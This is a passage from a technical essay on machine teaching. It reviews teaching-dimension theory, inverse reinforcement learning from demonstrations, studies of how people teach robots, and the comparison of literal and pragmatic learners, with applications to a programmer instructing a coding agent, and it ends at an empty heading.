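If an agent assumed every file was open until it saw an exception, it would need no examples to learn that there are no exceptions, and one to learn about any particular exception. Its preference for the simpler rule cuts the longest lesson from 200 examples to one. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) describes the general case, in which a learner ranks the rules and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher then only has to eliminate the rules ranked above the right one. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples this takes for the hardest rule.

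The recursive teaching dimension uses a ranking based on how easy the rules themselves are to teach. It sets aside the easiest rules, then the easiest of those left, and so on. Each rule has to be distinguishable only from the rules that remain. With the 200 files, every rule with an exception takes one example. Once those rules are set aside, only "no exceptions" is left, and it takes no examples.

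These measures can also be compared with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs to become nearly right. Zhu and colleagues report that the recursive teaching dimension grows no faster than the square of the VC dimension. The original teaching dimension has no such limit. In the files example, it is 200 while the VC dimension is 1.

Teacher and learner could shorten lessons much further by cheating. If they numbered the rules and the possible examples beforehand, the teacher could convey rule 17 by showing example 17, whatever its label. Every set of rules would then have a teaching dimension of 1, and the number would not measure how well examples work as evidence. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring a teaching set to work for any learner whose guess fits the examples.

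That requirement leaves no room for preferences, so later work uses a weaker one. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) requires a learner that has arrived at a rule to keep it when it sees more examples that fit. A secret code fails this test because an extra example can change the message even when the example's label fits the rule. But a programmer and her agent already share a code, English, so she can write "you may edit any file" instead of approving 200 edits.

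### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The teaching dimension counts examples and demands a perfect result. Zhu and colleagues give a more general formulation, in which the teacher chooses the set of examples D that minimises

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

Here θ̂ is what the learner concludes from D, the teaching risk measures how unhappy the teacher would be with that conclusion, and η is the weight she gives to cost. She can instead limit the risk and minimise the cost, or limit the cost and minimise the risk. If she allows no error and every example costs the same, minimising the cost gives the teaching dimension.

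Most learners reach θ̂ by solving a minimisation problem, typically to reduce their error on the examples while avoiding extreme answers. The teacher therefore has to solve the learner's problem to evaluate each lesson, and a pool of 100 examples contains about 75 million possible lessons of five examples.

Even a lesson with one example depends on the learner. Suppose the learner has to estimate θ in y = θx, and the true value is 1. Ridge regression, a common method, estimates θ from a single example (x, y) as xy/(x² + λ), where λ pulls the estimate towards zero.

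| Example shown | Estimate if λ = 0 | Estimate if λ = 1 | Estimate if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 (true) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| x = 1, y = 2 (exaggerated) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| x = 1, y = 3 (more exaggerated) | 3 | 1.50 | 1 |

The true example teaches the right value only if the learner's λ is zero. Otherwise the teacher has to exaggerate the example, and if she is wrong about λ, she will exaggerate by the wrong amount. Zhu and colleagues note that if she is unsure of λ, no finite set of examples lets her teach the value exactly. An honest teacher gives only true examples, so she has fewer lessons to choose from.

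Liu and Zhu worked out how many examples several learners of this type need. Under the original definition, a cut-off that can be any real number has an infinite teaching dimension, because there are infinitely many possible cut-offs between any two examples. A support vector machine needs only two examples, because it puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Examples at 0.29 and 0.31 therefore teach it a cut-off of exactly 0.3. Two examples are still enough when each has a thousand features, provided they are mirror images of each other across the boundary.

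A teacher who wants the learner's internal parameters to be exactly right may need many more examples than one who only wants the right boundary. For a support vector machine whose boundary has to pass through the origin, the number is λ‖θ*‖², rounded up, where λ is the strength of the learner's pull towards zero, θ* is the list of target parameters and ‖θ*‖ is its length. Doubling λ therefore roughly doubles the number of examples. These results also assume that the teacher can invent any example, but our programmer is unlikely to find two real changes that mirror each other in a thousand respects.

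### When cost means effort

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) defines the effort of a lesson as the work of creating the examples, delivering them and getting the learner to absorb them. In one version of the cut-off problem, the learner has trouble telling similar items apart, so two examples a distance ε apart take effort c/ε. The teacher then minimises log ε + c/ε, where the first term rewards precision. The derivative, 1/ε − c/ε², is zero when ε = c. If c is 0.05, she should place her examples 0.05 apart, because placing them closer would add more effort than the extra precision is worth.

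Sometimes the best choice is to give no examples. In another of Zhu's cases, the learner starts out undecided between two hypotheses. With one choice of his numbers, each example multiplies the odds in favor of the right hypothesis by about 2.7. The risk is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the right hypothesis.

| Examples given | Probability of the right hypothesis | Risk | Reduction from the last example |
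|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The teacher should give two examples if the penalty for each is 0.1, and none if it is 0.4. This follows from applying the break-even rule to one example at a time.

Counting effort can also change which method is best. Suppose our programmer takes three seconds to label a random change, ten seconds to answer a question from the agent, and two minutes to find a pair of changes that fall just on either side of her cut-off. Then seven questions take 70 seconds, which is less than the two minutes for the pair or the five minutes for 100 random labels. She may not know her cut-off until she thinks about particular cases. If she finds it by halving the range, she makes the same seven judgments the agent would have asked for.

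### Teaching a reward function

A demonstration is also an example, and what the learner gets from it depends on where the teacher starts. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied this with learners that use inverse reinforcement learning. As in the earlier grid simulation, the learner has to infer the weights, w, that the reward function gives to different features. When the teacher takes action a although she could have taken b, the learner infers that a is at least as good:

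w·(μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0.

Here μ_a is the total of each feature that she can expect after taking a, with later amounts counting for less, and μ_b is the same total for b. Each inequality divides the possible weights in two and rules out those on one side.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each light square it crosses and k points for each dark one. It knows that k is a whole number from 1 to 20, and the true value is 10, the ratio in one of Cakmak and Lopes's tasks. In this simplified version, the teacher always takes the cheaper route:

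| Routes from the starting point | Teacher takes | Values of k still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dark square or 2 light ones | light | 2 to 20 |
| 1 dark square or 9 light ones | light | 9 to 20 |
| 1 dark square or 11 light ones | dark | 1 to 11 |

All three demonstrations show the best possible behaviour, but the first rules out one value of k, the second rules out eight values and the third rules out nine. Together, the second and third leave only 9, 10 and 11 as possible values of k. As with the cut-off, the teacher should choose cases where the alternatives are almost equally good.

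Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights. On one of their two maps, it needed only one demonstration, which started where a short route with heavy penalties and a long route with light ones were almost equally attractive. With random starting points, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well on that map and about eight times as many on the other.

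However, the algorithm can stop too early. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) traces this to how the algorithm measures what is left to teach. The algorithm draws random weights and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the learner infers that their values are exactly equal. Random weights almost never satisfy an exact equality, so the count falls to zero and the algorithm stops, even if the learner still knows little about the other weights.

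Brown and Niekum's own method avoids this by requiring the teacher only to rule out reward functions that would lead the robot to behave differently from her, rather than to single out the true one. Their algorithm lists the inequalities that rule these out, drops the redundant ones, and greedily picks demonstrations until it has covered the rest.

Brown and Niekum compared their algorithm with the earlier one on 20 random grids with eight features, using one-step demonstrations. The earlier algorithm chose five to eight steps on average, depending on how many random weights it drew, and left the learner with the wrong action on 19–31% of squares. Brown and Niekum's algorithm chose 17 and left the learner with the wrong action on less than 1%. It ran in about a second, while the earlier one took between nine minutes and almost three hours.

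### How well people choose examples

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner could coach its teacher, because it knows what a good teaching set looks like even though it doesn't know the answer. It might explain that a teacher can convey a cut-off of 0.3, for instance, by showing one example at 0.29 and another at 0.31.

Cakmak and Lopes tried coaching of this sort with 80 people online. Participants picked starting points on a map, and the software drew the best path from each. The researchers asked everyone to choose informative paths, and told half of them that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its start are also good. Of the 40 people who got this advice, 17 chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with five of the 40 who didn't. The advice reduced the learner's average uncertainty in all four tasks, but by a statistically significant amount in only one.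 Some people assumed that the longest path was the most informative, and others started right next to the goal.

In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) had untrained people teach real robots. They measured teaching efficiency by dividing the share of test cases the robot could handle after the lesson by the number of demonstrations. A teacher whose robot can handle 90% of the cases after nine demonstrations scores 10%.

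In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand. The arm had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. Their median efficiency was 7.6%. It rose to 13.4% when a screen showed them, after each demonstration, which starting points would now work. That is an increase of 76%, to about 1.8 times the original figure, though Sena and Howard describe it as an improvement of about 180%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next brought the median to 14.0%, which was not a significant further gain. Everyone seems to have started without feedback, so practice may also have helped.

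The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a larger arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Four groups of nine received different feedback during the lesson:

| After a demonstration | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants the robot still could not handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
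| Robot repeats what it was shown | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Robot tries the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Robot tries plants the teacher picks | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

The last two columns are totals for each group. Teachers who saw the robot try the corners and the centre were about two-thirds more efficient than the average of the other groups. They could see where the robot was failing, so they rarely repeated themselves. Teachers who picked their own tests did much worse, which suggests that people need help choosing tests as well as examples.

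But the group with the highest efficiency also left the largest number of plants that the robot could not handle. Each trial took about 25 seconds, so the five trials after each demonstration took about two minutes, and a teacher had time for at most seven demonstrations. Some teachers may also have stopped because they thought the robot had learned enough. Efficiency here means learning per demonstration, and the experiment does not show that the feedback increased learning per minute.

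If a learner is simple enough, people can also work out how it behaves by watching it. Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, asked 800 people to teach a computer the borders on coloured maps by clicking on eight points per map, without telling them how it learned. Half taught a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each place the colour of the closest clicked point. The others taught a decision tree, which divides up the map with a series of if-then rules. Both groups did better than random clicking, but only the nearest-neighbour group clearly increased its lead over the twelve maps. That group improved faster when their earlier clicks stayed on the screen. With a nearest-neighbour learner, a person can see directly what each click does, whereas a click can rearrange a decision tree in ways that are hard to predict.

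### When the teacher does not know the learner

A teacher who does not know how the learner works can test it as she goes. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who cannot fully observe the learner's model and represents the examples differently from the learner. By giving the learner exams to estimate what it knows, this teacher can provably bring it to the goal faster than ordinary training would. The exams are extra work that a count of teaching examples leaves out.

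A lesson may also have several learners. Zhu and colleagues note that one set of examples generally cannot perfectly teach learners that use different algorithms, even if the teacher knows every algorithm. She has to choose between helping the worst learner and the average one. A programmer who puts examples in a shared instruction file faces this problem because her colleagues may use different agents and each agent's model will change.

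She also can't list the rules a language model could infer or calculate what it will infer from two examples, so the exact counts don't carry over to her agent, though the general advice probably does. She should show pairs of cases that differ in one respect and need different responses, choose cases near the boundary between responses, and avoid near-duplicates. Such examples rule out wrong rules for any learner that rejects rules that don't fit its examples. But the experiments above used much simpler learners, so she should try the agent on a new case before relying on it.

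If the learner has no helpful preferences, the teaching dimension gives a lower bound on the number of examples a person must provide, which can be enough to rule out a lesson. For example, if the teaching dimension is 200 and each example is a file edit that takes three seconds to approve, the lesson will take at least ten minutes, whichever files the person chooses. If it would save less time than that, the person should use a written rule or not teach at all. A low teaching dimension is much weaker evidence in favour of teaching, because even two examples can take a long time to find.

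## Showing versus doing, and how the learner should interpret it

A learner can infer more from an example if it knows that somebody chose it. Suppose a programmer shows her agent a change that rewrites 29% of a file and labels it "go ahead". The label fits any cut-off above 29%. But if the agent knows that she picked this change to teach it where the cut-off is, it can guess that the cut-off is only slightly higher, because otherwise she would have picked a larger change. If she had merely approved the next change that came along, the agent would have no basis for that guess.

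A learner watching someone work often can't tell whether she is teaching or just doing the job. How it should interpret her actions depends on how much people change their behaviour when they teach, and on what the learner loses if it guesses wrong.

### How people behave when they are teaching

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing someone else how to do it. Their model starts with a person who is simply doing the task, and who usually takes a good path but sometimes a worse one. An observer who expects this can use Bayesian updating to work out, from a path j, the probability P(R | j) that her reward function is R. A teacher who knows R then chooses among the possible paths according to

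P_show(j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α,

where the sum runs over all the paths j′ she could take. At α = 0 she picks a path at random, and as α grows she settles on the one that best reveals R. The same reasoning explains why someone teaching "even numbers" would give 2, 18 and 202 as examples instead of 2, 2 and 2.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The researchers told the others, the teachers, that their bonus would depend on how well a partner did after watching their moves. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone who sets off to the right could be heading for either, so the model predicts that a teacher who wants the upper goal will go up first. Across the two goals where the model predicted a difference, teachers took the more revealing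 path in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people simply doing the task. Teachers did this even though every path revealed the goal by ending there.

Teachers also swerved more often on their way to the lower right goal, which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers were trying to signal that they were now heading straight for it.

The second experiment used a map with white tiles, a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. Half also expected a partner to watch them, play on a different map, and add to their bonus by doing well there.

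| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Teachers went out of their way to walk over several safe colours, and some stepped back and forth where two of these colours met. These detours helped even a literal learner. Ho and colleagues found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the paths of people who were only doing the task.

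The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose any. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when it takes them a few extra seconds, but not how much reward they would give up to do it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) added a riskier task in *Communication in Action*. Certain tiles let the player jump over dangerous ones, but the jump sometimes failed, so a person who wanted to show what the tiles were for might have to risk a failed jump. The only model that predicted how people behaved was one in which they planned around what an observer would infer about their intentions.

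### Grass or pavement

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A robot watches someone walk to a destination. It knows that walking on the pavement is allowed, and it starts with a probability of 1/2 that walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, so a literal walker takes the grass half the time. A pedagogic walker always takes it, because that is the only way to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is off limits, both kinds of walker stay on the pavement.

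Seeing someone on the grass settles the question for any learner. Seeing someone on the pavement does not. A literal learner calculates that grass is allowed with probability

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

A pragmatic learner, which Milli and Dragan call a pedagogic robot, assumes that anyone who could have used the grass would have, so it lowers the probability to 0.

Either learner can be wrong about the walker. If a literal learner watches a pedagogic walker, it concludes too little, because it still gives the grass a one-in-three chance when the walker's choice of the pavement has ruled it out. If a pragmatic learner watches a literal walker, it concludes too much and is certain of something that is false a third of the time. A probability of zero also stays at zero no matter what evidence comes later, though a practical learner would allow for some noise and assign a very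 low probability instead.

To see what these mistakes cost, suppose the robot then has to decide whether to take a shortcut across the grass. The shortcut is worth 4 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 point if it isn't. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal learner expects to gain 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 of a point by crossing, so it crosses whatever it has seen. The pragmatic learner crosses only if it has seen someone on the grass. These are the average results:

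| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal walker | 1.5 | 1 |
| Pedagogic walker | 1.5 | 2 |

Each mistake here loses half a point. If the shortcut were worth only 1 point, both learners would stay off the grass after seeing someone on the pavement, so it would not matter which assumption the robot made.

### A ranking of the four pairings

The same order holds far beyond this example. Milli and Dragan prove it for every game in which the human and the learner share one payoff, including assistance games. Let U(human, learner) be that payoff. The proof has three lines:

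- U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic learner is the best possible response to a pedagogic human.
- U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal human does.
- U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal learner is the best possible response to a literal human.

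A pragmatic learner with a literal human therefore never does better than a literal learner with a pedagogic human. The proof holds even if the human is irrational, as long as her attempts to teach a literal learner don't leave the pair worse off than if she had not tried.

Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal learner is safer if the designer does not know how people will behave. The proof alone does not establish this, because it compares pairings that differ in both the human and the learner, and a designer can choose only the learner. Which learner is better depends on what share of its actual users teach. In the grass example, the pragmatic learner does better on average if more than half of the walkers are pedagogic. If the shortcut is worth 10 points instead of 4, the pragmatic learner's mistake loses 2 points while the literal learner's still loses half a point, so more than 80%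 of walkers have to be pedagogic. If the shortcut is worth 3 points, the threshold is a third.

A learner can also hedge. If it expects half of the walkers to teach, then after seeing someone on the pavement it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/5, between the literal learner's 1/3 and the pragmatic learner's 0. Hedging requires a good estimate of how many people teach and how they do it.

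### Literal learners and real teachers

Milli and Dragan used the data from the coloured-tile experiment to test both learners on real people. Each learner was given a participant's path and inferred which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were simply doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, even though the pragmatic learner was designed for them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the fair conclusion is that the literal learner did at least as well.

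The pragmatic learner did have the advantage when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed its model, so the problem was how real teachers differed from that model. One difference was that some of them hardly taught. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were simply doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach.

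Part of the problem is that some people teach and others don't. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed. But the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so real teachers must have also departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

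The pragmatic learner also had more ways to go wrong because it relies on more assumptions. Both learners need an assumption about how reliably people take the best path. The pragmatic learner also needs assumptions about how much a teacher values the learner's progress against her own points and how reliably she acts on both. Milli and Dragan took these settings from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), who had chosen them in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* so that simulated paths would look like human ones. Other settings might have suited the pragmatic learner better.

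Human learners had no such difficulty in an experiment reported in both of the later papers by Ho's group. The researchers showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. They told only some of these participants that the person on the screen was trying to show them which colours were safe. Watching a teacher's path raised the odds of a correct answer by about half, and believing that the person was teaching raised them by 14%. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, these effects would raise accuracy to about 86% and 82% respectively.

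Ho and colleagues found no significant sign that observers did worse when they wrongly believed they were watching a teacher. They should have done worse if a pragmatic interpretation is harmful when nobody is teaching. Instead, the instruction helped about equally with both kinds of path. Perhaps people interpret actions more flexibly than the pragmatic model predicts, or they may have paid more attention when they thought someone was addressing them.

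### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses when Milli and Dragan tried it. In their model, the person chooses each move as a teacher would with some probability, and otherwise as a literal demonstrator would. This predicted the teachers' moves far better than a model of either style alone, and a mixture of about half and half fit the group best.

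The reason is that predicting what someone will do is a different problem from inferring what she wants. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with an abstract example, which we can turn into a story about three paths through a park. A robot records nine people:

| Path | People going to the library | People going to the café |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 4 |

Model A predicts that someone going to the café takes the middle path a third of the time and the right path two-thirds of the time, as the six people did. Model B predicts the reverse. Both models make the same predictions for people going to the library. Model A gives the recorded walks four times the probability that Model B does, so it is clearly the better predictor.

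Now suppose the robot sees someone on the path and has to guess where she is going, treating the two destinations as equally likely beforehand. Both models get the left and right paths right, since only one kind of person uses each. For the middle path, Model A gives each destination a probability of 1/2, while Model B gives the café 2/3. Two of the three people on the middle path were in fact going to the café. Overall, Model A gives the nine true destinations a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and Model B gives them (1/3)(2/3)², or 14.8%. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but only two café-goers took the middle path.)

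This example depends on the robot also wrongly assuming that the destinations are equally popular. Twice as many people went to the café, and Model B's mistake happens to cancel out the robot's. If the robot started with the right belief about popularity, a perfect model of behaviour would also give the best inferences. But real models are never perfect, and the better predictor of two imperfect models can still be worse at inference. A model can predict behaviour well by capturing habits that people have whatever their goal, such as keeping to the right or pausing before a turn. Inference depends only on how behaviour differs between people with different goals, and the model may have those differences wrong.

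Studying human behaviour more closely can still be useful despite these problems. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that a small error in the model of the human can, in contrived cases, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so better models eventually lead to better inferences.

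### A literal learner that nobody can redirect

Literal learners also have a weakness. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the human cannot redirect a literal robot that starts out too confident in the wrong goal. The game's rules show why. The game starts with one block on top of another. The human adds a block, either at the side or on top, and then the robot adds the last one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair gains 1 point for each block in the right place and loses 1 for each block in the wrong place.

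Let b be the robot's initial belief that the human wants the wide shape. If she does, her only good move is to the side. If she wants the tall shape, both moves are equally good, so a literal human would choose the side half the time. After seeing her place a block at the side, a literal learner therefore believes that she wants the wide shape with probability

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

The arithmetic is the same as in the pavement example, where a person has to use the pavement if grass is off limits but may still use it if grass is allowed. No action can raise the robot's belief in the wide shape above this ceiling. Assuming that the human is more rational doesn't help, because the formula is already for a human who never makes a mistake.

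The robot builds whichever shape it thinks more likely. The ceiling exceeds 1/2 only if b is above 1/3. At b = 0.3, for example, its belief rises to 0.46 at most, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts with the top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets the wrong structure either way.

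The ceiling depends on how many good moves each goal allows. If the true goal has k equally good moves and the wrong goal has m, including those k, then seeing one of the k moves changes the robot's belief in the true goal from b to mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). A move that is the only good option under the true goal but one of ten under the wrong goal is strong evidence, and it can redirect the robot whenever b is above 1/11. If both goals allow the same moves, the robot learns nothing.

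### Redirecting a pragmatic learner at no cost

A pragmatic robot avoids the trap by reasoning about why the human would choose one of two moves that look equally good. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define this robot in steps. They start with a literal human, then add a literal robot that learns from her, and then a pedagogic human who anticipates that robot's response. The pragmatic robot assumes the human is pedagogic.

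There is a difficulty at the third step. If the literal robot always completes the tall shape, a human who wants the wide one gains nothing by choosing either move, so her choice can't signal anything. The researchers get round this by making the imagined literal robot slightly unreliable, so that it sometimes makes the move it thinks worse. With b = 0.1 and their standard setting for this noise, the formulas in the paper give the following values:

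| Human's move | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best move. A pragmatic robot that assumes a fully rational teacher can therefore take a block at the side to mean "wide" and one on top to mean "tall", however unlikely it first thought that goal was. Signalling the goal takes no extra effort, because someone who wants the tall shape needs a block on top anyway and loses nothing by placing it first, and someone who wants the wide shape has only one sensible move.

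Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible joint play when a game meets two conditions. First, no move may be among the best teaching moves for more than one goal. Second, making any of these moves for the goal it signals must leave the pair able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game fails the second condition because a person who makes one of each item at θ = 0.49 gives up some reward.

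Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions. For each human move, it calculates the literal robot's new belief and noisy response. It then calculates each move's value under each goal and lists the best moves for that goal. If a move appears on two lists, or using it would sacrifice reward, the algorithm reports that the method doesn't apply. Otherwise, the robot uses the lists to interpret the human's moves. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves each player has, so it stays manageable where fully solving the assistance game would not.

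The validation simulated the same block game without human participants. It confirmed that the literal robot's belief stops at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty as the assumed human becomes more rational. Real people may not be rational enough for the pragmatic robot's inference to be reliable. If the imagined literal robot is five times as consistent as in the table, the difference between a teacher's two moves shrinks to about 0.003 points under either goal. A perfectly rational teacher would still act on that difference, but a real person would hardly care, so a pragmatic robot could not safely treat her choice as a signal.

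### What the two papers support together

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game supports this for someone who knows the code, but the robot's responsiveness can be a nuisance to someone who doesn't. For example, a literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one.

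The payoffs in the paper can be used to work out which robot does better on average. Suppose the robot's initial belief is accurate, so that a share b of people really do want the wide shape, with b below 1/3. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and earns an average of 2(1 − b). The pragmatic robot earns 2 with people who teach and 1 + b with people who don't. It comes out ahead if the share of people who teach is greater than

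(1 − 3b)/(1 − b).

At b = 0.3 this is 14%, but at b = 0.1 it is 78%. When few people want the wide shape, a robot that always builds the tall one is rarely wrong, so a robot that treats every move as a signal does more harm than good unless most people intend the signal. Above b = 1/3, the two robots respond to the human's moves in the same way, so they do equally well.

The comparison changes if the initial belief is wrong. Suppose the robot starts at b = 0.1, but half the people want the wide shape. The literal robot then earns 1 point on average. The pragmatic robot earns 1.5 even if nobody teaches, and 2 if everyone does. This does not contradict Milli and Dragan's proof, which assumes that the literal learner is the best response to a literal human. A learner with a badly wrong initial belief does not meet that assumption.

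Together, the papers support a literal interpretation when the learner's initial belief is roughly right and people vary in how they behave. They support a pragmatic one when the learner may be confidently wrong or when most people are deliberately sending signals. A coding agent meets both situations. If the programmer moves one misplaced handler, she may only have been tidying what was in front of her, so the agent should not conclude that she is content with every file she left alone. If she writes a rule for API handlers, she is certainly teaching, and the agent can reasonably infer that she left out other kinds of file on purpose.

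### People teaching a live learner

Some researchers have let people directly teach literal and pragmatic program synthesisers, which look for a program that fits the examples a person gives. A guessing game with three cartoon faces shows how the pragmatic version works. One face is plain, one has glasses, and one has glasses and a hat. If someone describes a face only as "glasses", a literal listener gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. A pragmatic listener reasons that a person who meant the face with the hat would probably have mentioned the hat, so it gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4.

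In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), 48 people tried to get two robots to reproduce grid patterns by placing a few symbols as examples. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess. People needed about 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several reported that the pragmatic robot only needed the corners of a pattern marked, while the literal one needed the empty space around it marked. People taught the pragmatic robot about as efficiently as the ideal teacher it was designed for, but fell well short of that teacher with the literal robot. This suggests that people naturally expect a listener to infer more than the examples literally show.

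The gap was wider in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023), where 30 participants taught text patterns made up of 0s and 1s. When they could give only examples that fitted the pattern, they succeeded 95% of the time with a pragmatic learner and 51% with a literal one. With the literal learner, they had to fall back on examples that did not fit, which they found hard to think of.

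Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, replayed the examples from both studies to both kinds of learner, including the kind that the person had not been teaching:

| Examples people gave | Literal learner succeeds | Pragmatic learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, to a literal learner | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| Grid patterns, to a pragmatic learner | 15.5% | 91.8% |
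| Text patterns, to a literal learner | 28.3% | 88.3% |
| Text patterns, to a pragmatic learner | 13.3% | 81.7% |

The second and fourth rows exaggerate the difference, because people stopped giving examples once the pragmatic learner understood, which was often too early for a literal one. The other two rows are more convincing, because there people had adapted to a literal learner and kept going until it succeeded or they gave up, yet the pragmatic learner still understood them more often.

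Exact pragmatic reasoning is slow because the learner has to consider every program and every example the person might have given instead. Pu and colleagues replaced it with one fixed ranking of all the programs, and the learner picks the highest-ranked program that fits the examples. They prove that some such ranking puts the programs that fit a single example in the same order as the full calculation would. With several examples, the ranking only approximates the full calculation, but it ran more than 100 times faster. In a live test with eight people and 3,500 text patterns, the ranked learner succeeded 94% of the time and the literal learner 66%.

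The people in these studies had no reason to place a symbol on a grid or type a string of digits except to teach, so the pragmatic learner was almost bound to be right in assuming that they were teaching. This may help explain why the results look like the reverse of Milli and Dragan's. The participants in the coloured-tile experiment were also earning points for themselves, and nearly a third of the teachers behaved more like people who were simply doing the task. They also never saw how the learner interpreted their paths, whereas the people teaching the synthesisers could watch each guess and adjust.

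An experiment to decide between the two papers would combine a real job with a live learner. People could play the block game for points over many rounds, half of them randomly assigned a literal robot and half a pragmatic one. The robot's initial belief should be accurate for some players and badly wrong for others. Some players should know how their robot interprets them, while the rest have to find out from its mistakes. The researchers should compare the points each pair earns, since a recorded path can't show how a person would have adapted to a different robot.

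It would be most useful to observe how people who want the tall shape begin. About half of those who ignore the robot should start with the top block, since they have no reason to prefer either move. If the robot correctly believes that 10% of people want the wide shape, the pragmatic version earns more only if at least eight in nine of those who want the tall one start with the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot is the better choice, even when its initial belief is accurate, if practice brings players to that level. If players stay near one half, Milli and Dragan's advice holds for any robot whose initial belief is reasonably good.

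## Asking for lessons and checking that they were learned

Someone who teaches an assistant unprompted first has to notice what it doesn't know. The assistant can take over some of this work by asking questions. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared robots that asked people about their household objects with robots whose users led all the teaching. Users spent less effort looking for gaps in the robot's knowledge when it asked, though their overall workload did not differ significantly. People know their own routines but not which details a robot needs. One participant could answer each question but couldn't tell whether the robot had overlooked anything else.

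### Questions a person can answer

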